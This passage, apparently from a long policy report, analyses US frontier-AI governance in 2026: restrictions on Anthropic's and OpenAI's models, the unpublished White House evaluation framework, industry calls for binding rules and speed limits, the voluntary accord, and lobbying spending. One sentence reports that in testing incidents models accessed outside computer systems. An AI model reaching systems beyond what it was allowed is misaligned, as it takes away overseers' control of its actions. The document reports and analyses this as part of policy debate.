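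Anthropic did not estimate lost sales in either of its posts about the controls, so the claim that rivals took its business remains untested. Its closest rival was poorly placed to take that business, because GPT-5.6 was unavailable for the first two weeks of Fable 5's absence and limited to about 20 partners for the rest. Fable 5 then returned eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Customers who wanted a substitute in June could use GPT-5.5, an open-weight model, or Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8.

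David Sacks thought the policy endangered the national lead. On 29 June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quoted him as saying that Trump had been right a year earlier to pursue a "pro-innovation" strategy and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Sacks had earlier hoped that a 30-day window would not delay releases, but OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6 after working with officials for a month.

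### The case for one process

Anthropic asked in its 30 June post for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Altman's memo was less specific, promising to work with the government "and others in industry" on a more sustainable approach. Both companies had a practical reason to want a common process, because officials had restricted their models but not every competitor's.

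Cooperation may have made Anthropic and OpenAI easier to restrict. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and OpenAI had shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do before releasing it. xAI had signed its testing agreement only in May, along with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not part of that announcement. If officials impose customer-by-customer approval on the developers that show them the most, other developers have a reason to show officials less. In the two-company game, this increases the reward for skipping review. A process that also bound Meta and xAI would remove that reward.

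Established companies might also like rules that keep competitors out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that creates an anti-competitive "moat". A rule limited to frontier developers would do little to protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Meta and xAI, which can afford to have their models tested. Ferguson would have a much stronger case if the rule also covered small developers.

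The June restrictions also came before officials had finished their rules. OpenAI complained that companies and the government were operating without the concrete standards that Trump's order had called for. Anthropic made a related point about jailbreaks, which have no agreed scale of severity, so developers don't know which to fix first and governments don't know when to act. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting one. Under the proposal, evaluators would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

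- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Amazon's researchers and the Commerce Department might have disagreed, but with a published scale they would have had to say which score they disputed. On 12 June, Anthropic instead had to guess what the government was worried about.

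### The unpublished framework

Trump's order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said on 3 August it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials held staff-level meetings with selected companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among the attendees. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds Google to the companies that would learn the details. Neither list includes xAI, but neither is presented as complete.

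Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported after the meetings that only participating companies would see the framework's text. Outsiders therefore know little about the terms of government access beyond the order's 30-day limit. The framework is supposed to set those terms, including confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against leaks by insiders, and to settle who the trusted partners are. Outsiders cannot tell whether allied governments are among them.

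The threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But it also means that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in June. The order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official acknowledged this but said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Publishing the deadlines, the terms of access or a way to challenge a decision would do very little to help an attacker.

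Semafor reported that companies that officials had not briefed might decline to take part because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. It quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, who called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Biden's reporting duty was compulsory, but companies could read its thresholds and list of required reports. Thierer is therefore right that the new framework is harder to plan for, though he could not have known that it was more burdensome without seeing it. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote on X that the country could not regulate such important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

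Smaller and open-source developers, or others on their behalf, complained of being left out. On 8 September, Semafor reported that more than 25 organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. Officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the August preview. Open-weight models did have some defenders there, since officials discussed them and Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open-source AI, sent staff, but Nvidia and Meta are in a very different position from a start-up that can't get an invitation.

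Unclear rules are also a bigger risk for open-weight developers. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and add a classifier, and OpenAI could limit GPT-5.6 to 20 partners, because both companies controlled access to their models. A developer can do none of this after publishing a model's parameters. If officials want to restrict such a model, they have to act before its release, and the developer has to know by then whether the rules cover it.

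The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported on 15 September that the government had produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios and US Chief Technology Officer Ethan Klein had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy said it would continue the lawsuit.

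The administration then turned to a voluntary accord with six companies, signed on 29 September, in which the companies promised to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent move in the opposite direction from the June order. Officials and the six companies met on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), does not mention the framework. It isn't publicly known whether officials have changed the framework since August or used it to review a particular model.

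### Whether formal review would have been more predictable

After Trump called off the first signing in May, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that officials would go on controlling AI case by case. The next two months went much as they expected. Anthropic lost its model on a Friday evening without a written explanation, and OpenAI had to get its customers approved one at a time by a method it could not describe. The people who fought formal review may have helped cause this.

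Sacks's twelve-day delay of the order can't explain why officials had no framework in June. If Trump had signed the first version on 21 May, its 60 days for designing a framework would have run until 20 July. By then the government had already lifted its controls on Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 was on general sale. With the earlier start, officials might have agreed on temporary rules a little sooner.

The May draft would not have protected Anthropic even with the framework in place, because it covered voluntary access before release, which Anthropic had already given the government. The Commerce Department acted after the release in response to a new finding, using powers that neither version of the order limited. OpenAI's case is closer to what the order describes. A finished framework might have set a time limit on the partners' preview or explained how officials choose customers, but nobody outside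 the process can tell whether the August text does either.

A broader version of the claim is more convincing. If Congress had created the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023, companies would probably have had published criteria and a way to appeal by the summer of 2026. Instead, Altman and other executives publicly opposed prior approval, and Congress passed nothing. When a model alarmed officials, they used whatever powers they had. But industry opposition was only one reason there was no law, since hardly anyone in Congress was pressing for licensing.

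People who think informal control would have come anyway can cite events from the spring, when the White House reportedly limited access to the first Mythos model and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. On this view, officials were reacting to the models' capabilities and would have done the same under almost any rules. Axios's source made a similar point about GPT-5.6, saying, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber."

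Formal rules can also give officials new ways to be arbitrary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting the government help choose trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Sacks could add that he predicted voluntary review would become compulsory, and that within a month OpenAI found it hard to refuse. The Fable 5 controls support his case less strongly, because the Commerce Department did not need a review scheme to impose them.

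How predictable a formal process is therefore depends on what it contains. Most developers have to guess at the rules if the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished. Anthropic's proposed statute would make the process more predictable, because a court could hold officials to its criteria. But it would not have prevented the events of 12 June unless Congress had also limited the use of export controls against models that had passed review.

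## The companies' calls for binding rules in autumn 2026

Between July and December 2026, leaders of several frontier developers asked for binding limits on their own industry. They still based their argument on competition, but now said that any company that slowed down would fall behind unless its rivals had to slow down too.

The companies gave two main reasons for binding rules. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in several incidents that summer, models from OpenAI and other developers had accessed outside computer systems during testing (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason, because officials had just restricted their models without published rules. Both companies had responded by asking for a common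 process.

### The June proposals and the employees' letter

OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for federal legislation in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review. It proposed making CAISI's evaluation of frontier models compulsory before release. But CAISI would have no power to block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. In the earlier example of six models arriving 15 days apart, a single team that needed 30 days for each model could meet a 30-day deadline for at most three of them.

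Anthropic went further on 10 June, when it called on Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. The company objected that such a power should come from a statute, as it had already proposed before the controls were imposed.

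Anthropic's plan would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if their developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It addressed the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic (2026) also proposed public spending to make society more resilient to biological attacks and cyberattacks, which would help even if a reviewer missed a dangerous model.

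On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The letter was more cautious than its title suggests. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to use that option yet. They named no enforcer and proposed no power to stop a release. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. This wording probably helped attract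 signatures from companies that disagreed about regulation.

### The September proposals

OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress, before it adjourned, to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. The rules would depend on a model's capabilities and apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier.

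Lehane did not say who would enforce these rules or whether anyone could stop a release. He referred readers to the June plan, under which CAISI could not stop one. He also wrote that governments should agree on when development should slow or stop, which goes beyond testing finished models, but he did not propose a way to make a company stop.

OpenAI would keep backing state laws until Congress acted, hoping that Congress would later adopt their common terms. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that day, including the two on AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

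Three days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models were trained.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
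3. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to make other developers match it. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Their job would be to verify and report, and Amodei did not give them a veto over releases.

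He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could study current models to learn what goes wrong. Gaining that time is a more demanding goal than anything in Trump's June order, whose 30-day window would give officials time to test one model but would not slow work on the next one.

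Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted at the time that none of the companies had named a forthcoming model it would delay.

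### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The government could block unsafe models, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

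In September Amodei had raised the idea of an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement, without saying how long any delay should last. He now suggested that American law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column of 2 December, that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

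VandeHei and Allen collected statements by other leaders from the same few days. Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a rule could stop a model's training or release, depending on who judged the proof. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Hassabis and Suleyman endorsed regulation in general terms, so their statements commit their companies to much less than Amodei's list would.

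| Proposal | Main requirements | Who would check or enforce | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | International work on tools for pacing AI development | Nobody named | None |
| OpenAI's September post, read with its June plan | Tests, independent assessments and incident reports | CAISI would evaluate models | None for CAISI |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | Embedded evaluators, then agreed limits on progress | Evaluators would verify and report | None for the evaluators |
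| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Five principles, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Government, with outside auditors and evaluators | Yes, and a power to block training |

### What the waiting period would cost

Unlike pre-release review, the waiting period would let a developer sell the model during the 60 to 90 days unless officials blocked it. But the developer's researchers would have to keep using the previous model in their work on the next one.

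The delay therefore depends on how much the new model would have sped up the companies' research. If it would have made research *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days, provided the project lasts longer than the wait. With a 90-day wait, the delay is about eight days if the model speeds up research by 10%, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule would cause little delay while people still did most of the work, and more as AI took over.

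This loss would also recur with each generation, unlike a delay that affects only a model's release. If each new model doubled the speed of research, two generations would lose a total of 90 days. That is about 42% of the seven-month American lead over China, if Chinese developers kept their pace. The China claim is therefore stronger against Amodei's speed limit than against a 30-day review.

Amodei's answer was to slow China by other means. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and the equipment to make them. He also wanted to stop China from renting computing power in foreign data centers, and to protect American models from theft and distillation. In his first essay he had claimed that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or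 the United States' lead in AI". Companies would keep their commercial advantage if the rules bound every American developer, but keeping the American lead depends on whether export controls would slow Chinese developers as much as the rules slowed American ones. Amodei did not estimate this in the essays.

He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He therefore agreed with Sacks that losing the lead to China would be dangerous, the premise Sacks had used against Trump's order in May. They disagreed about how much of the lead the country could safely give up.

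### Why the companies say they cannot slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that progress might soon need to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees' letter similarly argued that no single company or country can slow things down by itself.

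In the two-company game, calling for binding rules is the position of a company that would gladly submit to review along with its rival but fears submitting alone. That fear is a better reason to have rules that bind everyone than to have no rules, although the companies used to cite it against rules.

A private agreement among the companies might not solve the problem, because American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to delay new models could be treated as one. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, however, said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

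Companies can slow down alone, though at some sacrifice, and Altman's remark helps correct the claim that they cannot. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

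In the same account, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Google did not visibly slow down in the meantime, although Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace in September. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases show the risk Anthropic took by waiting alone, though they don't show that Google cut corners on safety.

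Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary version of the speed limit. It bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require four to six times as long. The difference roughly suggests how much longer a delay he would accept if his rivals faced the same rule, although Anthropic could lengthen its own later.

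Investors did not clearly react badly to the delay. Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq less than two weeks before the second essay, and its shares were trading about 8% higher on the day the essay appeared. One day's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that shareholders will abandon a company for slowing down.

### The charge that rules would protect incumbents

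David Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that large developers could absorb the "fixed costs" of compliance, particularly if they sold only one family of models. He thought the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, has also argued that the rules would protect incumbents.

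Many people suspect that the companies want rules for competitive advantage. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that they might "just want regulation to cement their market position and block new competitors". Vice President JD Vance said the requests struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown benefits the leading company if it makes it harder for others to catch up.

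The companies mainly reply that their proposals would exempt small developers. Lehane excluded start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and wrote that frontier rules should not become a way to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt a business that customized a small model, so Sacks's point about custom models does not apply to them. VandeHei and Allen note that some safety advocates would prefer to cover smaller models too, because people can download and modify them. Sacks would have a much stronger case if Congress followed that advice.

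An exemption for start-ups does not fully answer the charge. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, objected that regulating frontier developers would let incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". The burden would fall on a new company just as it became large enough to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's threshold for research spending makes this more likely, because a developer could cross it before earning anything. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research could afford a $2 million audit, or 0.2% of that budget. A waiting period or a blocked release would hurt it more.

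In response to the charge, Lehane also wrote that frontier developers already set most of their own rules, and that public standards with independent checks would reduce that private power. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei likewise said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This is a good argument for regulation in general, but it doesn't show that the companies' preferred version would constrain them much.

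Some critics think it would constrain them too little. thezvi doubted that risk reports and audits would do much to restrain a company determined to game them, and wrote that embedded evaluators had not received the full access promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued that slowing development was not enough and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

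### How to tell safety from self-interest

The companies could be worried about their models and still hope to profit from regulation. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, said Anthropic was asking public investors to pay for "safety credibility". Promises that demand little of a company are therefore poor evidence of sincerity, because it would make them whether or not it was worried. Its willingness to act against its own commercial interests and accept unwelcome provisions in a bill is better evidence.

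Anthropic's six-week delay worked against its own commercial interests. A company interested only in blocking rivals would have little reason to slow its own training before a law bound anyone else. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's public offering, which he said would be "ill-advised" given the safety concerns, may also have worked against his company's interests. But he may have had financial reasons as well, and the postponement did not harm OpenAI's competitors.

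The design of the speed limit also counts against the simplest version of the capture charge. Under the formula above, the developer whose new model speeds up research the most loses the most time. If Anthropic had such a model and a rival did not, the rule would narrow Anthropic's lead. The rule would suit Anthropic only if it expected a competitor to pull ahead, for instance Google, which has much greater resources.

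Amodei's November positions on preemption and liability are hard to explain as self-protection, because they would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits. A company seeking protection would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted limited preemption, saying it should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters outside a federal law's safety functions. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed letting companies use compliance as a defense against liability.

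OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, called a version of it disastrous in 2025, and wanted shared limits on superintelligence in 2026. New evidence about AI's dangers could explain the last change, as could growing hostility to AI in Congress and among the public. OpenAI's June plan called for compulsory examinations but gave CAISI no power to block a model's release.

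The best evidence of a company's motives would come from private negotiations over a particular bill. Public support for compulsory testing would be weak evidence of concern for safety if the company's lobbyists were trying to raise thresholds, weaken penalties or add a broad preemption clause. The safety motive would be more credible if the company kept supporting the bill after legislators added a power to block its own models. It would also help to know whether the company's demands stayed the same when it fell behind its competitors.

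### The White House response and the accord

Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. He told reporters that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that his opposition to regulation was one obstacle to agreement in Congress.

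Distrust of the companies was another obstacle to regulation. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) found broad agreement that the industry needed oversight, but little trust in the industry or in safety advocates who came from inside it. Accusations of regulatory capture could therefore block regulation even when the companies supported it.

The administration also considered a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for AI, but the draft stalled. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own industry's members, usually under a government regulator's supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI might have given companies a lawful way to coordinate, but Sacks's critics and Karpf would still have asked who controlled it.

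Instead, on 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new legal requirements. The companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of their models during training and deployment, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
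- an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the other three.

The table compares these promises with what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted from a law.

| Issue | What the companies had asked for by the end of September | White House Accord |
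|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory national rules | Voluntary |
| Tests before release | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI (OpenAI) or independent testers (Anthropic) | Company monitoring, with outside checks on whether it works |
| Outside evaluators | Access like an employee's (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | An auditor or evaluator, with no set level of access |
| Power to block a release | Yes (Anthropic), no (OpenAI) | None |
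| Incident reports | Clear reporting rules | Reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Pace of development | Shared limits, with government support | None |

The outside audit came closest to what Amodei had proposed, and he later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord established no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore satisfy it with a different auditor and standard. The accord permits either an embedded evaluator who watches training every day or an auditor who visits once a year, though the evaluator would learn far more.

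The accord also does little about the competitive problem. A company that neglected its promises would save time and money, and no official could fine it under the accord. Public commitments have some force, since a broken promise could embarrass a company and its board committee would have received the warnings. Meta's signature may matter most for that reason, because the company had funded campaigns against state AI rules and Zuckerberg now publicly praised "multiple layers of audits and reviews".

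The signatories left open the possibility of binding rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage conceding that it might eventually be sensible to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying the four layers would still not require government review before release, because none of them involves showing a model to an official.

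### Action since the accord

VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The dates set on 3 December for carrying out the accord don't change that, because the accord is voluntary. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's second essay had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bill closest to the companies' requests was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July.

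Under the bill, private verifiers licensed by the government would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. These terms come from *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the bill. Unlike OpenAI's June plan, the bill would give the government a way to stop a release, though only with a judge's approval. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general a similar route to court.

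The November elections made a federal law more likely but did not settle what it would contain. Lau and colleagues report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60. Lehane hoped Congress would act before it adjourned, which left only a few weeks.

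## Research on lobbying and regulatory capture in AI policy

People who study AI lobbying rely on federal disclosures, interviews, news reports and the comments that companies send to agencies, because outsiders rarely see the private negotiations that would best reveal what a company wants from a bill. These sources show how much effort companies put into influencing policy and some of the arguments they use, but it is much harder to show that the lobbying changed a decision.

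### Federal lobbying by six companies

A company must report its federal lobbying quarterly once it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter on its own lobbyists, or $3,500 on an outside firm, according to *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026). The table shows six companies' lobbying spending in millions of dollars.

| Company | Early figure | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
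|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 (Jul–Sep 2023) | 7.1 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.0 (Jul–Sep 2023) | 4.1 | 5.3 | Usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 (Jul–Sep 2023) | 2.6 | About 3 | At least 2 |
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 (Jul–Sep 2023) | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.38 (all of 2023) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 (all of 2024) | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |

The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and, for OpenAI, from a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Tech Oversight (2026) published the totals for January to March, and Issue One, which campaigns against money's influence in politics, those for April to June. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's spending for the latest quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones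 en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives that quarter's figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, as well as Nvidia's 2024 total. The entries for Google and Microsoft are the usual quarterly minimums reported in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Spending by the newer lobbyists has grown fastest. OpenAI spent four times as much in the latest quarter as in all of 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and has outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta's spending has changed little by comparison but still exceeds that of Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

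Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for the six companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Issue One reported that in the second quarter, 31 lobbyists came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six, so companies that disagree about regulation may be paying the same firm.

Nvidia's totals are not strictly comparable with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Infobae notes that Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the lobbying law's. The tax definition also includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, but it covers fewer federal officials. Infobae put Nvidia's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million, but the quarterly figures in the table add up to $4.7 million.

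### What the filings leave out

A company lists the subjects it lobbied on but reports one spending total for all of them. For Meta, Google and Microsoft, the subjects include content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The totals therefore don't show how much these companies spent on AI, or on pre-release review in particular. Even Anthropic, which sells only AI, reported lobbying on children's online safety and data centers' electricity costs in its latest filing.

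Counting every organization that mentions AI makes the problem worse. In the third quarter of 2023, AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million lobbying on subjects that included age discrimination in hiring through AI. If all of that counted as AI lobbying, AARP would have outspent Google. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. But an outside lobbying firm reports one fee per client, so any such estimate depends on how the analyst divides fees between subjects.

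The filings are more useful for showing which subjects matter to a company. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (July 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that federal rules on releasing new models had become one of the main lobbying issues after the government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's latest filing lists cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors.

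Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject in a lobbying disclosure does not reveal which side a company took. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's record spending of $2.11 million, some of which may have paid for lobbying in favor of review. The company had asked Congress to make testing compulsory and give the government power to block releases.

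Some of the most effective contacts may not appear in lobbying filings. A person who spends less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client need not register as a lobbyist, so a company may not have to list its chief executive even if he regularly calls the president. David Sacks, who called Trump before the review order was withdrawn in May 2026, was a presidential adviser, not a company lobbyist. Super PACs report their election spending in separate filings.

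### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts in Europe or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

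In each interview they presented a table of possible channels of influence and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. Interviewees most often named these six:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an AI arms race with China |
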